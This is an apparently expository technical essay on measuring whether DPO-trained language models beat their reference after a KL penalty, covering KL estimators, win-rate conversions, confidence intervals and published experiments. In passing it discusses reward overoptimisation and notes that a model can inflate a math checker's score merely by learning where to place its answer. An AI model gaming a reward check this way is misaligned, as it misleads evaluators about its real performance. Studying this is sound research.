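If the evaluator relies on a reward model instead, λ can correct for the reward model's errors. Suppose judges check a sample and find that the reward model overstates the improvement by 0.1 at 10 nats and by 0.2 at 20 nats. Setting λ to 0.01 per nat corrects for this. The correction assumes that the error keeps growing in proportion to KL, but later work on responses outside the preference data suggests that KL is too weak a penalty for this error.

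### The case for charging nothing

Most users will never know or care how probable a model's responses were under an earlier model. A KL penalty also applies to harmless changes. If the reference opens one response in a thousand with a certain phrase and the trained policy opens every response with it, that alone adds 6.9 nats of KL, which subtracts 0.69 of reward at a price of 0.1 per nat. There is also little reason to stay close to a poor reference.

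Some developers have dropped the KL penalty from training. Luo and colleagues cite two reinforcement-learning methods from 2025, DAPO and GSPO, that removed it so that models could learn more. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also trained without it, as did Shenfeld and colleagues, whose reinforcement-learning models forgot little. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 to GRPO with no KL penalty, and found similar gains and forgetting except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

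These results are weaker evidence about DPO. The experiments mostly used tasks with answers that a program can check, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own samples, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with right and wrong answers, this leads to the correct policy nearest the starting point. An explicit penalty then adds little. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses and has no such tendency. A developer who leaves KL out of the training objective can also still penalise the finished model's KL when evaluating it.

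A price of zero makes the net gain equal to the rise in reward, so it is right only if the reward measure captures everything the evaluator values. That condition is hard to meet. Thede and colleagues describe an 80-billion-parameter model that, after training on legal data, scored 0.4% higher on a test of general knowledge and 0.7% higher on instruction following, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. A reward measure built from English-language preferences would not detect this loss.

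But an incomplete reward measure doesn't make KL a good substitute for what the measure leaves out. Gölz and colleagues show that when people disagree, DPO can fall well short of the best achievable average satisfaction, even with unlimited comparisons. Limiting the KL doesn't fix this. The worst-case shortfall, relative to the best policy within the limit, can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices respond to differences in satisfaction, whereas without a limit it grows at most quadratically.

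An evaluator can therefore defend a price of zero if they have tested the trained model on everything that matters and subtracted any losses from the gains. Otherwise, a positive price is a reasonable allowance for what the tests missed, although its size is largely a matter of judgement.

### Reporting the break-even price

Readers will reasonably use different prices, so developers should report the break-even price alongside the reward rise and the KL. Each reader can then apply their own price.

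Developers should report the break-even figure with its unit. The run in the opening example breaks even at 0.2 points per nat under the reward model with a noise scale of 4 points. Dividing by 4 gives 0.05, which a reader can compare with β. Developers should also say which prompts they used, whether the KL is per token or per response, and whether they have already subtracted any losses on other abilities. If they have, a reader whose λ also accounts for forgetting would count those losses twice.

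## Measuring true reward and KL on a trained model

To find a break-even price, an evaluator has to measure the rise in true reward and the KL divergence for the same policy on the same prompts. One set of samples can serve for both:

1. Choose prompts that played no part in training or in picking the checkpoint. The checkpoint with the highest net gain on one set of prompts owes part of its lead to luck, so its figure on that set is too high.
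2. Sample responses to each prompt from the trained policy and from the reference, with the same temperature, truncation settings and length limit for both.
3. Score all the responses with one measure of reward, and hide from any judge which policy wrote which.
4. Compute the log-probability of each of the trained policy's responses under both policies, and estimate the KL from the differences.
5. For each prompt, take the trained policy's average score and subtract the reference's average score and λ times the KL. The mean over prompts is the net gain.
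6. Calculate a confidence interval from the variation between prompts.

The arithmetic is easy, but the reward measure and the KL estimate can each be wrong by enough to reverse the answer.

### Known rewards, reward models and checkable tasks

The cleanest experiments use a known reward function. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier to label the preferred continuation in each pair. They then scored the trained policies with the same classifier, so they measured the reward that had determined the preferences.

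The evaluator still has to choose whether to measure reward as the classifier's probability or convert it to log-odds. Suppose training raises the probability of a positive review from 90% to 99% on every prompt, at a KL of 5 nats and a penalty of 0.1 per nat. The net gain is 0.09 − 0.5 = −0.41 if reward is the probability, but 2.40 − 0.5 = +1.90 if it is the log-odds. The preference labels don't determine which scale is right, because the classifier always chose the more positive review and both scales rank reviews in the same order. The evaluator therefore has to set the penalty for the scale in use.

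Few tasks have a known reward, so researchers often use a large reward model in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labels the preference pairs and, after training, scores the new policy's responses. If the experimenter draws each label at random, with the Bradley-Terry probability for the two gold scores, the noise scale is exactly 1 and β is already in the unit of the gold reward. The gold score is the true reward by definition within the experiment, but it may differ from human judgement. The match is least certain on responses unlike the gold model's training data, which a policy far from its reference is likely to produce. Outside such an experiment, an evaluator should avoid a reward model fitted to the same preference pairs as the DPO run, because the reward model and the policy may share the same errors.

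Some tasks have answers that a program can check. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. They averaged accuracy over 32 responses to each problem. Kruzhilov tested DPO models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify. Checks like these don't depend on a judge's taste, but they measure only what the program looks at. The mathematics checker reads the answer from a marked box, so a model can score higher just by learning to put its answer there. The reward is also in a different unit. A rise of 10 percentage points in accuracy at 20 nats breaks even at 0.005 per nat, which can't be meaningfully compared with a β of 0.1.

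DPO's implicit reward can't replace any of these, because its average rises whether the policy gets better or worse. In the earlier three-response example, one policy puts 97% of its probability on a response that appears in no preference pair. At β = 0.1, that policy's average implicit reward rises by 0.50, even though nobody has judged the response. The implicit reward is more useful on held-out preference pairs, where we can use it to test whether the policy ranks new pairs as people do, but this test doesn't measure how good the policy's own responses are.

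### Judges and win rates

For summaries or open conversation, the usual measure is a win rate w, the share of comparisons in which a judge, either a person or another language model, picks the model's response over another. The usual conversion to reward is the log-odds of w, ln[w / (1 − w)].

Under Bradley-Terry, this conversion is exact if the trained policy's response is better by the same amount in every comparison. Real differences vary, and because the win rate flattens near 0% and 100%, its log-odds can then be far from the mean difference:

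| Reward difference | Mean difference | Win rate | Log-odds of win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 on every prompt | +1.5 | 82% | +1.50 |
| +4 on half the prompts, −1 on the rest | +1.5 | 63% | +0.51 |
| +1 on 80% of prompts, −6 on the rest | −0.4 | 59% | +0.34 |

In the last case the policy wins most of its comparisons while its average reward falls, because a disastrous response counts as only one loss. An evaluator can avoid this problem by fitting a reward model to the judge's choices and averaging its scores. Collecting many judgements on each pair also works in principle, since the log-odds for a single pair equal its reward difference. But if one response wins all ten judgements, the estimated log-odds are infinite, so the estimates need to be shrunk towards zero.

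Many published win rates are against a third party, which calls for two conversions. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time at temperature 0. To turn this into a rise over the reference, one also needs the reference's win rate against the same human summaries. Their study of judges has both halves. It pits DPO and the supervised model that DPO started from, both at temperature 0.25, against the same opponent, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Subtracting one log-odds from the other gives an approximate rise in reward:

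| Judge | DPO win rate | Reference win rate | Approximate rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 43% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, asked which summary is better | 47% | 27% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4, also asked which is more concise | 54% | 32% | 0.91 |

By these figures, replacing people with GPT-4 raises the break-even KL coefficient by about half, but the sample is too small to be sure. With 272 human responses for DPO and 122 for the reference, the 95% interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.17 to 1.04, even if all the responses were independent. On the DPO comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (67% to 70% of the time, against 65%). GPT-4 could still consistently favour one policy despite this agreement on single comparisons, and that would distort the average.

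The best-known bias in judges is towards longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did when the prompt asked only which was better, and they used a prompt that also mentioned concision for their main results. Suppose a judge's log-odds of choosing a response rise by 0.4 when it is twice as long as the other. If DPO doubles the length of the responses, length alone adds 0.4 to the measured log-odds. One correction is to fit a logistic regression of the judge's choices on the difference in log length. The intercept then estimates the log-odds for responses of equal length.

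AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark of responses to instructions, reports length-controlled win rates for this reason. Kruzhilov used it on the two UltraFeedback runs with nearly equal validation losses. Their length-controlled win rates differed by about 14 percentage points, so the loss did not reflect a large difference in quality as well as in KL. Length control can overcorrect where people want the extra detail, and the best way to check how much of the length effect to remove is a small human study of the same responses.

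### Estimating the KL from samples

Let δ be the log-ratio of a response sampled from the trained policy. It is the log-probability of each token under the trained policy minus its log-probability under the reference, summed over the response, including the end-of-response token but not the prompt. The KL is the expected value of δ, so δ itself is the simplest estimator. A single δ can be negative, and so can the average of a small sample, although the KL cannot.

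Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared this estimator with two others. Later papers call the three k1, k2 and k3:

- k1, the plain estimator: δ
- k2, the squared estimator: δ² / 2
- k3, the always-non-negative estimator: δ + e^(−δ) − 1

The squared estimator is also never negative, but it is biased, meaning that its average over unlimited samples is not the KL. k3 is unbiased because the term it adds to δ, e^(−δ) − 1, averages to zero. Here e^(−δ) is the reference's probability for the response divided by the trained policy's, so its average over the trained policy's samples is the sum of the reference's probabilities, which is 1. The added term is large when δ is low, which cancels some of the variation between samples.

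The two-response prompt shows when this helps. The reference again gives each response 50%, and the trained policy gives the better one either 73.1% (a margin of 1) or 99.99%:

| Estimator | Mean at 73.1% (true KL 0.111) | Standard deviation of one sample | Mean at 99.99% (true KL 0.692) | Standard deviation of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1, plain | 0.111 | 0.44 | 0.692 | 0.09 |
| k2, squared | 0.104 | 0.05 | 0.244 | 0.36 |
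| k3, always non-negative | 0.111 | 0.08 | 0.692 | 49.9 |

Near the reference, k2 and k3 vary far less than k1, and the bias of k2 is small. When the trained model gives the better response 99.99% of the time, k3 is still unbiased but useless in practice. A thousand samples have a 90% chance of containing only better responses, and the estimate is then 0.193, less than a third of the true value. If one worse response turns up, the estimate jumps to about 5.2. k1 avoids this problem because it uses the logarithm of the extreme ratio instead of the ratio itself.

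In Schulman's examples with pairs of normal distributions, k1's disadvantage shrinks as the KL grows. At a KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of one k1 sample was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At a KL of 0.5, the ratios were 2 for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3, but k2's bias had grown from 0.2% to 25%. In a small simulation in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), k2 and k3 had lower mean squared error than k1 when there were few samples, but k2 did worse when there were many, because more samples don't reduce bias.

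A DPO policy can end tens of nats from its reference, much further than any of these examples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the mean of k2 as half the variance of δ plus half the square of the KL. If the true KL is 20 nats, k2 applied to whole responses averages at least 200. For a response with a log-ratio of 20, the exponential term in k3 is e^(−20), which is practically zero, so the estimate is about 19. The missing nat comes from extremely rare responses with very large k3 values, which most samples don't include.

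Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested these estimators on a DPO model. They trained a small GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts taken from the openings of held-out reviews. With one response per prompt, the plain estimator gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k3's lower estimate to numerical instability in the probability ratio, and its higher variance to negative reviews that were likely under the original model but that the trained one almost never writes. A sample that missed some of those rare reviews would also give a lower estimate. Rescaling k3's added term by its best coefficient removed the bias but left the standard deviation no smaller than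 the plain estimator's.

Their own proposal applies a classical technique called Rao-Blackwellisation, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. At each position in a sampled response, the plain estimator uses the log-ratio of the one token that the policy happened to pick. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator uses the exact KL between the two policies' next-token distributions at that position, which is a sum over the whole vocabulary:

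estimate = sum over positions t of KL(π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y_<t))

Here y_<t is the response before position t. If each response in the two-response example is a single token, every sample gives exactly 0.111. In longer responses, the estimate varies only with which earlier tokens the policy sampled. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased, never negative, and never more variable than the plain one. On their DPO model it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would. The extra computation is small, because a language model already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step. But the evaluator needs those full distributions from both models, and some software keeps only the probability of the chosen token.

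Libraries often compute k3 for each token and add up the results. Shah and colleagues confirm that this sum is also an unbiased estimate of the whole-response KL. It is steadier than k3 computed on whole responses, since one token's probability ratio is rarely as extreme as the product of hundreds. It can still become very large if a response contains a token whose probability training has reduced to almost zero. Computing k1 per token or per response gives the same result, because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

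Much of the recent work on these estimators concerns training, and its rankings don't apply to measurement. Training depends on an estimator's gradient, which can be biased even when its value is not. Shah and colleagues saw training collapse when they subtracted a k3 penalty from the reward, and *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that only k2 gave stable training at the whole-response level. The best choice for measuring a finished DPO model's KL is the Rao-Blackwellised estimator if the full distributions are available, and the plain estimator otherwise.

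Rounding can also distort the KL estimate, mostly for policies that have barely moved from the reference. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that rounding the two policies' log-probabilities separately can erase the small difference between them, and that this affects all three sampled estimators. The absolute error is usually tiny at 32-bit precision but grows at lower precision. In the 16-bit format BF16, numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so a whole-response log-probability of −301 cannot be stored exactly. Two such roundings can shift a log-ratio by up to 2 nats. Evaluators should compute and add log-probabilities in at least 32 bits. They can test the whole procedure by running it with the reference in both roles and checking that the KL is zero.

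### Errors in measuring KL

The most common shortcut is to average log-ratios over the responses in the preference dataset, since the training code has already computed them. This average is not the KL, because those responses were not sampled from the trained policy. In the three-response example, the policy that puts 97% on C has log-ratios of −3.11 for A and −3.81 for B. Their average over the dataset is −3.46, while the true KL is 2.10 nats.

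A negative figure at least shows that something is wrong. With k3, the same shortcut gives 29.3, which looks plausible for a DPO run but is 14 times too high. PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that on tokens from any other source, the result is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of the KL.

Confusing per-token with per-response KL usually causes a larger error. At 0.5 nats per token, a 300-token response is 150 nats from the reference, so a penalty of 0.1 per nat comes to 15. An evaluator who applied the penalty to the per-token figure would deduct only 0.05. One of Kruzhilov's models, trained on HelpSteer3 with β = 0.01, ended at a similar distance, 0.54 nats per token.

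Multiplying a per-token figure by the average length recovers the per-response KL only if the per-token average weights every token equally. For example, if one response has 10 tokens and a total log-ratio of 20 nats, and another has 400 tokens and a total of 40, the mean per response is 30 nats. Dividing the total of 60 nats by the total of 410 tokens gives 0.146, and multiplying by the mean length of 205 tokens gives 30 again. But if the software first averages within each response, it gets 2 and 0.1, with a mean of 1.05, and multiplying by 205 gives 215 nats. It is simpler to sum the log-ratios over each response and not divide by length at all. The per-token figure can also fall while the per-response KL rises, if training makes responses longer. A policy that goes from 200 tokens at 0.10 nats each to 400 tokens at 0.07 has moved further from its reference, from 20 nats to 28.

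Temperature changes the policy. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 doubles the log-odds between any two candidates for the next token. In the two-response example with single-token responses, a trained policy with a margin of 1 at temperature 1 has a margin of 2 at temperature 0.5. The reference stays at 50% at both temperatures. With a KL coefficient of 1, the net gain is 0.120 at temperature 1 and 0.053 at temperature 0.5. An evaluator who measures reward at temperature 0.5 and KL at temperature 1 gets 0.381 − 0.111 = 0.270, more than twice the net gain any policy can achieve on this prompt. This mistake is easy to make when software samples at one temperature but returns log-probabilities computed at another.

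At temperature 0 each policy gives only one response to a prompt, and if the two responses differ the KL is infinite. A model can still be judged at temperature 0 if its KL is measured from the reference at temperature 1. For each prompt, this KL is minus the log-probability that the reference gives to the trained policy's response. The reference's reward should then also be measured on samples at temperature 1. Truncated sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, causes a milder form of the same problem, because the KL is infinite if the trained policy can produce a token that truncation removes from the reference.

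Computing KL on truncated responses also underestimates it. Each additional token adds a non-negative amount to the expected KL, so the KL over the first 100 tokens is a lower bound for the whole response. If KL accumulates evenly and responses average 300 tokens, the truncated estimate omits two-thirds of the total. Scoring complete responses while computing KL on truncated ones therefore makes the policy look better than it is.

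### A confidence interval over prompts

The unit for the interval is the prompt, because responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other. Kruzhilov estimated KL from 8 responses to each of 256 validation prompts, or 2,048 responses in all. Suppose an evaluator measures net gain on a sample of that shape. The true net gain has a standard deviation of 1.5 between prompts, and single responses to a prompt vary around its mean with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average is then

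√[(1.5² + 1² / 8) / 256] = 0.096

Treating all 2,048 responses as independent would give a standard error of 0.040 and an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Even unlimited sampling from the same 256 prompts would only reduce the standard error to 0.094. Drawing one response from each of 2,048 different prompts would reduce it to 0.040, so adding prompts is better than adding responses per prompt when prompts are plentiful.

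With a win rate, the evaluator can bootstrap a 95% interval for the net gain. Each round draws a new list of prompts at random from the original list, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the win rate, its log-odds, the KL and the net gain. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the net gains is the interval. Each prompt's judgement and log-ratio stay paired when it is drawn, so the interval also accounts for any correlation between them.

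Suppose a judge compares the two policies on 400 prompts and prefers the trained policy's response on 300 of them. The 75% win rate has log-odds of ln 3, or about 1.10. If the estimated KL is 20 nats and the penalty is 0.1 per nat, the total penalty is 2 and the net gain is −0.90, so the trained policy does worse than its reference. The net gain would be zero at a penalty of 1.10 / 20, or about 0.055 per nat. At 0.1 per nat, the trained policy would have to win 88% of comparisons to offset the penalty.

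If individual log-ratios have a standard deviation of 12 nats, the standard error of the KL is 0.6 nats, which adds an error of 0.06 to the KL penalty. The log-odds have a standard error of about 0.12, so most of the uncertainty comes from the judgements, and further effort should go into those. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval is about −1.16 to −0.65 for the net gain and 0.043 to 0.067 for the break-even KL coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.05, the net gain is +0.10 with an interval from −0.14 to +0.33, so 400 prompts are too few to tell which policy is better.

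The interval accounts for sampling error but not for bias in the reward measure. If the trained responses are twice as long and the judge adds 0.4 for doubled length, the reward gain falls to 0.70 and the break-even KL coefficient to 0.035. Uneven improvement can have the opposite effect, because the estimate from the win rate can then understate the mean gain. Reward differences with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.4 also produce a 75% win rate, and a mean gain of 2 would exactly offset the penalty for 20 nats at a coefficient of 0.1. An evaluator can't distinguish that case from a uniform improvement of 1.10 using the win rate alone, so a result this close to break-even calls for a measure that scores responses individually.

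The interval also applies to only one trained model. Another run with the same settings but a different random seed would give a different reward and KL, so a claim about a training recipe, rather than one checkpoint, needs several runs and an interval that includes the variation between them.

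## What experiments found when they plotted reward against KL

Researchers comparing training methods often plot each trained policy's reward against its KL from the reference policy, which sits at zero KL. A policy's net gain is its height above a straight line with slope λ through the reference's point, so a policy below the line is worse than the reference once KL is counted. The slope of the line joining the reference to a policy is the value of λ at which that policy's net gain is zero.

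However heavily KL is penalised, some policies can still score higher than the reference after the penalty is subtracted. Near the reference, the best achievable reward rises with the square root of the KL, so at first it rises faster than any penalty proportional to KL. When the penalty is heavy, though, the policies that beat the reference have barely moved from it. It is more useful to ask whether the policy a developer would actually choose beats the reference after the penalty. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) notes that researchers customarily compare methods by their win rates at a given KL. Published plots seldom answer the question because this comparison leaves out the reference.

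### The 2023 sentiment experiment

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL for a film-review experiment in which the same sentiment classifier labelled the pairs and scored the trained policies. They prompted GPT-2-large with the first two to eight tokens of a review. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations from the supervised model and paired them in all six possible ways, which made 150,000 pairs. They ran DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and compared it mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12. They did 22 runs in total, including some with simpler methods, and measured reward and whole-response KL after every 100 training steps.

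DPO had the highest reward at every KL value. It also beat PPO runs trained directly on the classifier's score, so an inaccurate reward model can't explain PPO's lower reward.

Two policies with equal KL receive the same penalty, so the difference between their rewards equals the difference between their net gains, whatever the penalty per nat. The plot is therefore good evidence that DPO was better than PPO on this task, but both could still be worse than the reference. For example, if at 10 nats DPO raises the reward by 0.4 and PPO raises it by 0.3, a penalty of 0.1 per nat makes their net gains −0.6 and −0.7.

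The ceiling test gives a partial answer. The classifier preferred whichever continuation it gave the higher probability of being positive, so the reward is presumably that probability, which can't exceed 1. These are the resulting limits on KL if each of the four values of β serves as the price:

| Price per nat | Largest KL that could break even | The same, if the reference already averages 0.5 |
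|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 nats | 10 nats |
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 5 nats |
| 1 | 1 nat | 0.5 nats |
| 5 | 0.2 nats | 0.1 nats |

The average of 0.5 is only illustrative. With a KL penalty of 0.1 per nat, a PPO run that reached its target of 12 nats would be worse than the reference, and so would any DPO checkpoint at that distance, however positive its reviews. The small GPT-2 that Amini and colleagues trained with DPO on a similar task ended 6.76 nats from its reference. On this reward scale, its reward gain can't offset a penalty above about 0.15 per nat.

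Using β as the weight on KL is hard to justify in this experiment. The classifier's choices contain no noise, so s is zero in Kruzhilov's relation β = λ / s, and the weight λ is zero for every β. With perfectly consistent labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so β affects how quickly a run moves away from the reference but doesn't set a finite margin at which the run should stop.

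The experiment also suited DPO unusually well, because the pairs came from the reference policy, there were many of them, and the labels were never wrong. PPO did better than DPO in the summarisation experiments with human preference data described below.

### Reward that rises and then falls

Rafailov and colleagues had noticed a slight drop in DPO's win rate late in their dialogue training and wondered whether it was overoptimisation. A year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) returned to the question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, comparing DPO with IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same margin. IPO moves each margin towards a fixed target, while SLiC stops increasing a margin once it is large enough.

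The experiments used Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. Each model had supervised fine-tuning, then one epoch of training on about 92,000 preference pairs. Combining three losses, three model sizes and seven values of β gave 63 runs. Intermediate checkpoints were also tested. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's own.

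For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL to a peak and then fell. The runs that moved furthest from the reference reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the data, or about 180 training steps at their batch size of 128. The learning rate warmed up over the first 150 of those steps. After the peak, the KL kept growing while the win rate fell. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a single drop would prove little, but the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes. It also appeared in DPO and SLiC runs with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on a dialogue dataset.

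Overoptimisation depended heavily on model size. At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did, won fewer comparisons, and began to overoptimise almost at once. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none with IPO. Larger models may therefore get more reward from each nat of KL, although three sizes are too few to extrapolate to current models. A penalty on length changed the relationship between KL and win rate but didn't prevent the decline in win rate. Another attempt to prevent it is chi-squared preference optimisation, a later variant of DPO that penalises large departures from the reference more strongly.

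Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the results with a curve from earlier work on reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL, the curve is

R = d × (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data, and neither is the training β. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the curve, so conclusions shouldn't depend much on the exact formula.

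The formula gives zero at zero KL, which suits a reward measured relative to the reference. But a supervised model wins some of its comparisons with human summaries, so its win rate doesn't start at zero. Calculating net gains from these experiments would require converting both the trained policy's and the reference's win rates to rewards, then subtracting the reference's. The paper plots the KL at each peak but doesn't tabulate it, so the break-even KL coefficient can't be calculated precisely.

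The curve is still useful for seeing how a KL price changes the best place to stop. Let R be the rise in reward over the reference, and suppose that it peaks at 1 when the KL is 16 nats. This requires a = 0.597 and b = 0.25, which are invented values:

| KL (nats) | Rise in reward | Break-even price | Net gain at 0.05 per nat | Net gain at 0.1 per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.55 | +0.50 |
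| 4 | 0.85 | 0.21 | +0.65 | +0.45 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.063 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| 36 | 0.89 | 0.025 | −0.91 | −2.71 |
| 64 | 0.61 | 0.010 | −2.59 | −5.79 |

The checkpoint with the highest reward is at 16 nats of KL. The best net gain comes at about 3.5 nats with a KL penalty of 0.05 per nat, and at about 1.8 nats with a penalty of 0.1. At the higher penalty, the checkpoint with the highest reward is worse than the reference, even though an earlier checkpoint from the same run is clearly better than the reference.

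Past the peak, more training makes the policy worse however heavily KL is weighted, even if the weight is zero. But a policy past the peak isn't necessarily worse than the reference on reward alone. On this curve, reward falls back to the reference's level only when KL reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak, or 118 nats in the example.

### Break-even prices for summarisation

None of these studies reports the regularised utility of both a DPO policy and its reference, so readers have to work out the net gain from separate figures. *REBEL* (2024) has the most complete set. It proposes an online method of the same name and tests it on the same Reddit summaries. It reports a reward-model score and a GPT-4 win rate for the supervised model and each trained policy, along with the KL, all averaged over three seeds.

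DPO raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score from −0.51 to 0.10 at a KL of 29.6 nats. This gain of 0.61 outweighs the KL penalty only if the penalty coefficient is below 0.021 per nat. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's score rose from −0.38 to 2.40 at 64.3 nats, which gives a break-even coefficient of 0.043. Win rates against human summaries, which provide a second estimate of the improvement, rose from 24.9% to 42.7% for the smaller model and from 28.2% to 53.7% for the larger one. These are increases of 0.81 and 1.08 in log-odds.

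The table repeats the calculation for PPO and for iterative DPO, an online version that applies the DPO loss to fresh samples labelled by the reward model. Both break-even columns are calculations from the published figures:

| Size and method | Rise in reward-model score | KL (nats) | Break-even price from score | Break-even price from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 0.61 | 29.6 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
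| 1.4B, iterative DPO | 2.24 | 29.7 | 0.075 | 0.033 |
| 1.4B, PPO | 2.25 | 29.3 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| 2.8B, DPO | 2.78 | 64.3 | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| 2.8B, iterative DPO | 2.75 | 28.1 | 0.098 | 0.052 |
| 2.8B, PPO | 2.75 | 27.2 | 0.101 | 0.061 |

With a KL penalty of 0.01 per nat, both DPO policies beat their reference policies by both score and win rate. At 0.05, both are worse than their references, with net gains of −0.87 and −0.44 by score and −0.67 and −2.13 by win rate. At 0.02, the smaller policy is still ahead by both measures, but the larger one is ahead by score and behind by win rate.

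The win rate is probably a better guide than the reward-model score. For the smaller policy at least, the reward model was trained on the same preference pairs as DPO, so the two may share errors. The larger DPO policy also matched PPO's reward-model score but won only 53.7% of its comparisons with human summaries, while PPO won 67.4%. DPO's score seems to reflect an improvement that didn't show up in GPT-4's judgments. The win rates are uncertain too. If each rests on 600 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for the break-even KL coefficient is about 0.019 to 0.036 for the smaller DPO policy and 0.013 to 0.021 for the larger one. Converting the win rates to log-odds also assumes that the improvement is fairly even across posts.

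A KL of 64.3 nats is very large for such short texts. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the average is at least 1.2 nats per token. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) used the same task and model size, and its DPO policy ended only 37.3 nats from the reference with almost the same win rate, 52.6%. Its supervised model won 31.6%, which gives a rise of 0.88 in log-odds and a break-even KL coefficient of 0.023. The paper does not report DPO's reward-model score, so there is no second estimate. The plain DPO run by Song and colleagues, also on Reddit summaries, ended at 44.9 nats with a 1.4B model, about 1.5 times as far as the *REBEL* run of that size. How far DPO moves evidently depends on training details as well as the task, and much of the extra distance may bring no improvement.

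These figures also come only from the end of training. If the reward rose steeply and then levelled off, as in the 2024 experiments, earlier checkpoints would have had higher break-even KL penalties. The figures therefore show that these DPO policies did not beat their reference at a penalty of 0.05 per nat, but they don't show that DPO could never do so.

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* plots reward against KL for PPO and for its own method by grouping test-set results by their KL. Each method's points therefore come from different responses by one finished policy. They don't show how reward changed as training moved the policy away from its reference, so they aren't a sound basis for choosing when to stop training.

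Some studies report the improvement but not the KL, in which case we can calculate how large the KL could be before it cancelled the gain. With a 6.9B model, *REBEL* reports that DPO raised the win rate against human summaries from 45.2% to 68.4%, a rise of about 0.96 in log-odds. At a penalty of 0.05 per nat, the policy beats its reference only if its KL is below about 19 nats. Another experiment used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of its own responses, the best and worst of five according to a reward model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 44.9%, or about 1.01 in log-odds, which would offset about 20 nats at the same penalty. Scores on six other benchmarks, including general knowledge and mathematics, changed by less than one point each. An evaluator who uses the KL penalty to account for untested losses could reasonably choose a lower one after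 seeing those results.

### Online and offline training at equal KL

Unlike DPO, an online method keeps sampling new responses from the policy as it changes. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how much this sampling matters at the same KL. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so their results are only indirect evidence about DPO, although they expected DPO to behave similarly.

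An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model relabelled the pairs in four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open conversation. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on those pairs. The online policies had the same size and starting point but trained on fresh pairs of their own responses. A smaller preference model, trained on the same relabelled data, chose the winner in each new pair, so the online method had no additional golden labels to learn from.

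To give offline training a fair chance, Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs over several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, but used one fixed set of hyperparameters for online training. Online training still did better in general at equal KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Its advantage was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Both kinds of training overoptimised, with win rates that rose and then fell as the KL grew.

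At equal KL, an online policy with a higher reward also has a higher net gain, however heavily KL is weighted. This comparison does not establish where the reference falls on these plots. A trained policy could lose most of its comparisons and still be much better than the reference, because the win rates are against a strong policy trained online with the golden model itself.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the online method did better because it sees a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. This helped little, except on open conversation, where it closed most of the gap with the online method. They also tried pairs written by the finished online policies, which were much better than the supervised model, but the offline policy still improved only slightly on its reference. With so small a rise in reward,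 its net gain could be positive only if the KL or the weight placed on it was also small.

Training on responses similar to those the reference policy would write did help. This fits the 2023 sentiment experiment, where the pairs came from the reference policy and DPO did very well. For summarisation, people compared responses written by other models, which may be one reason DPO did worse there.

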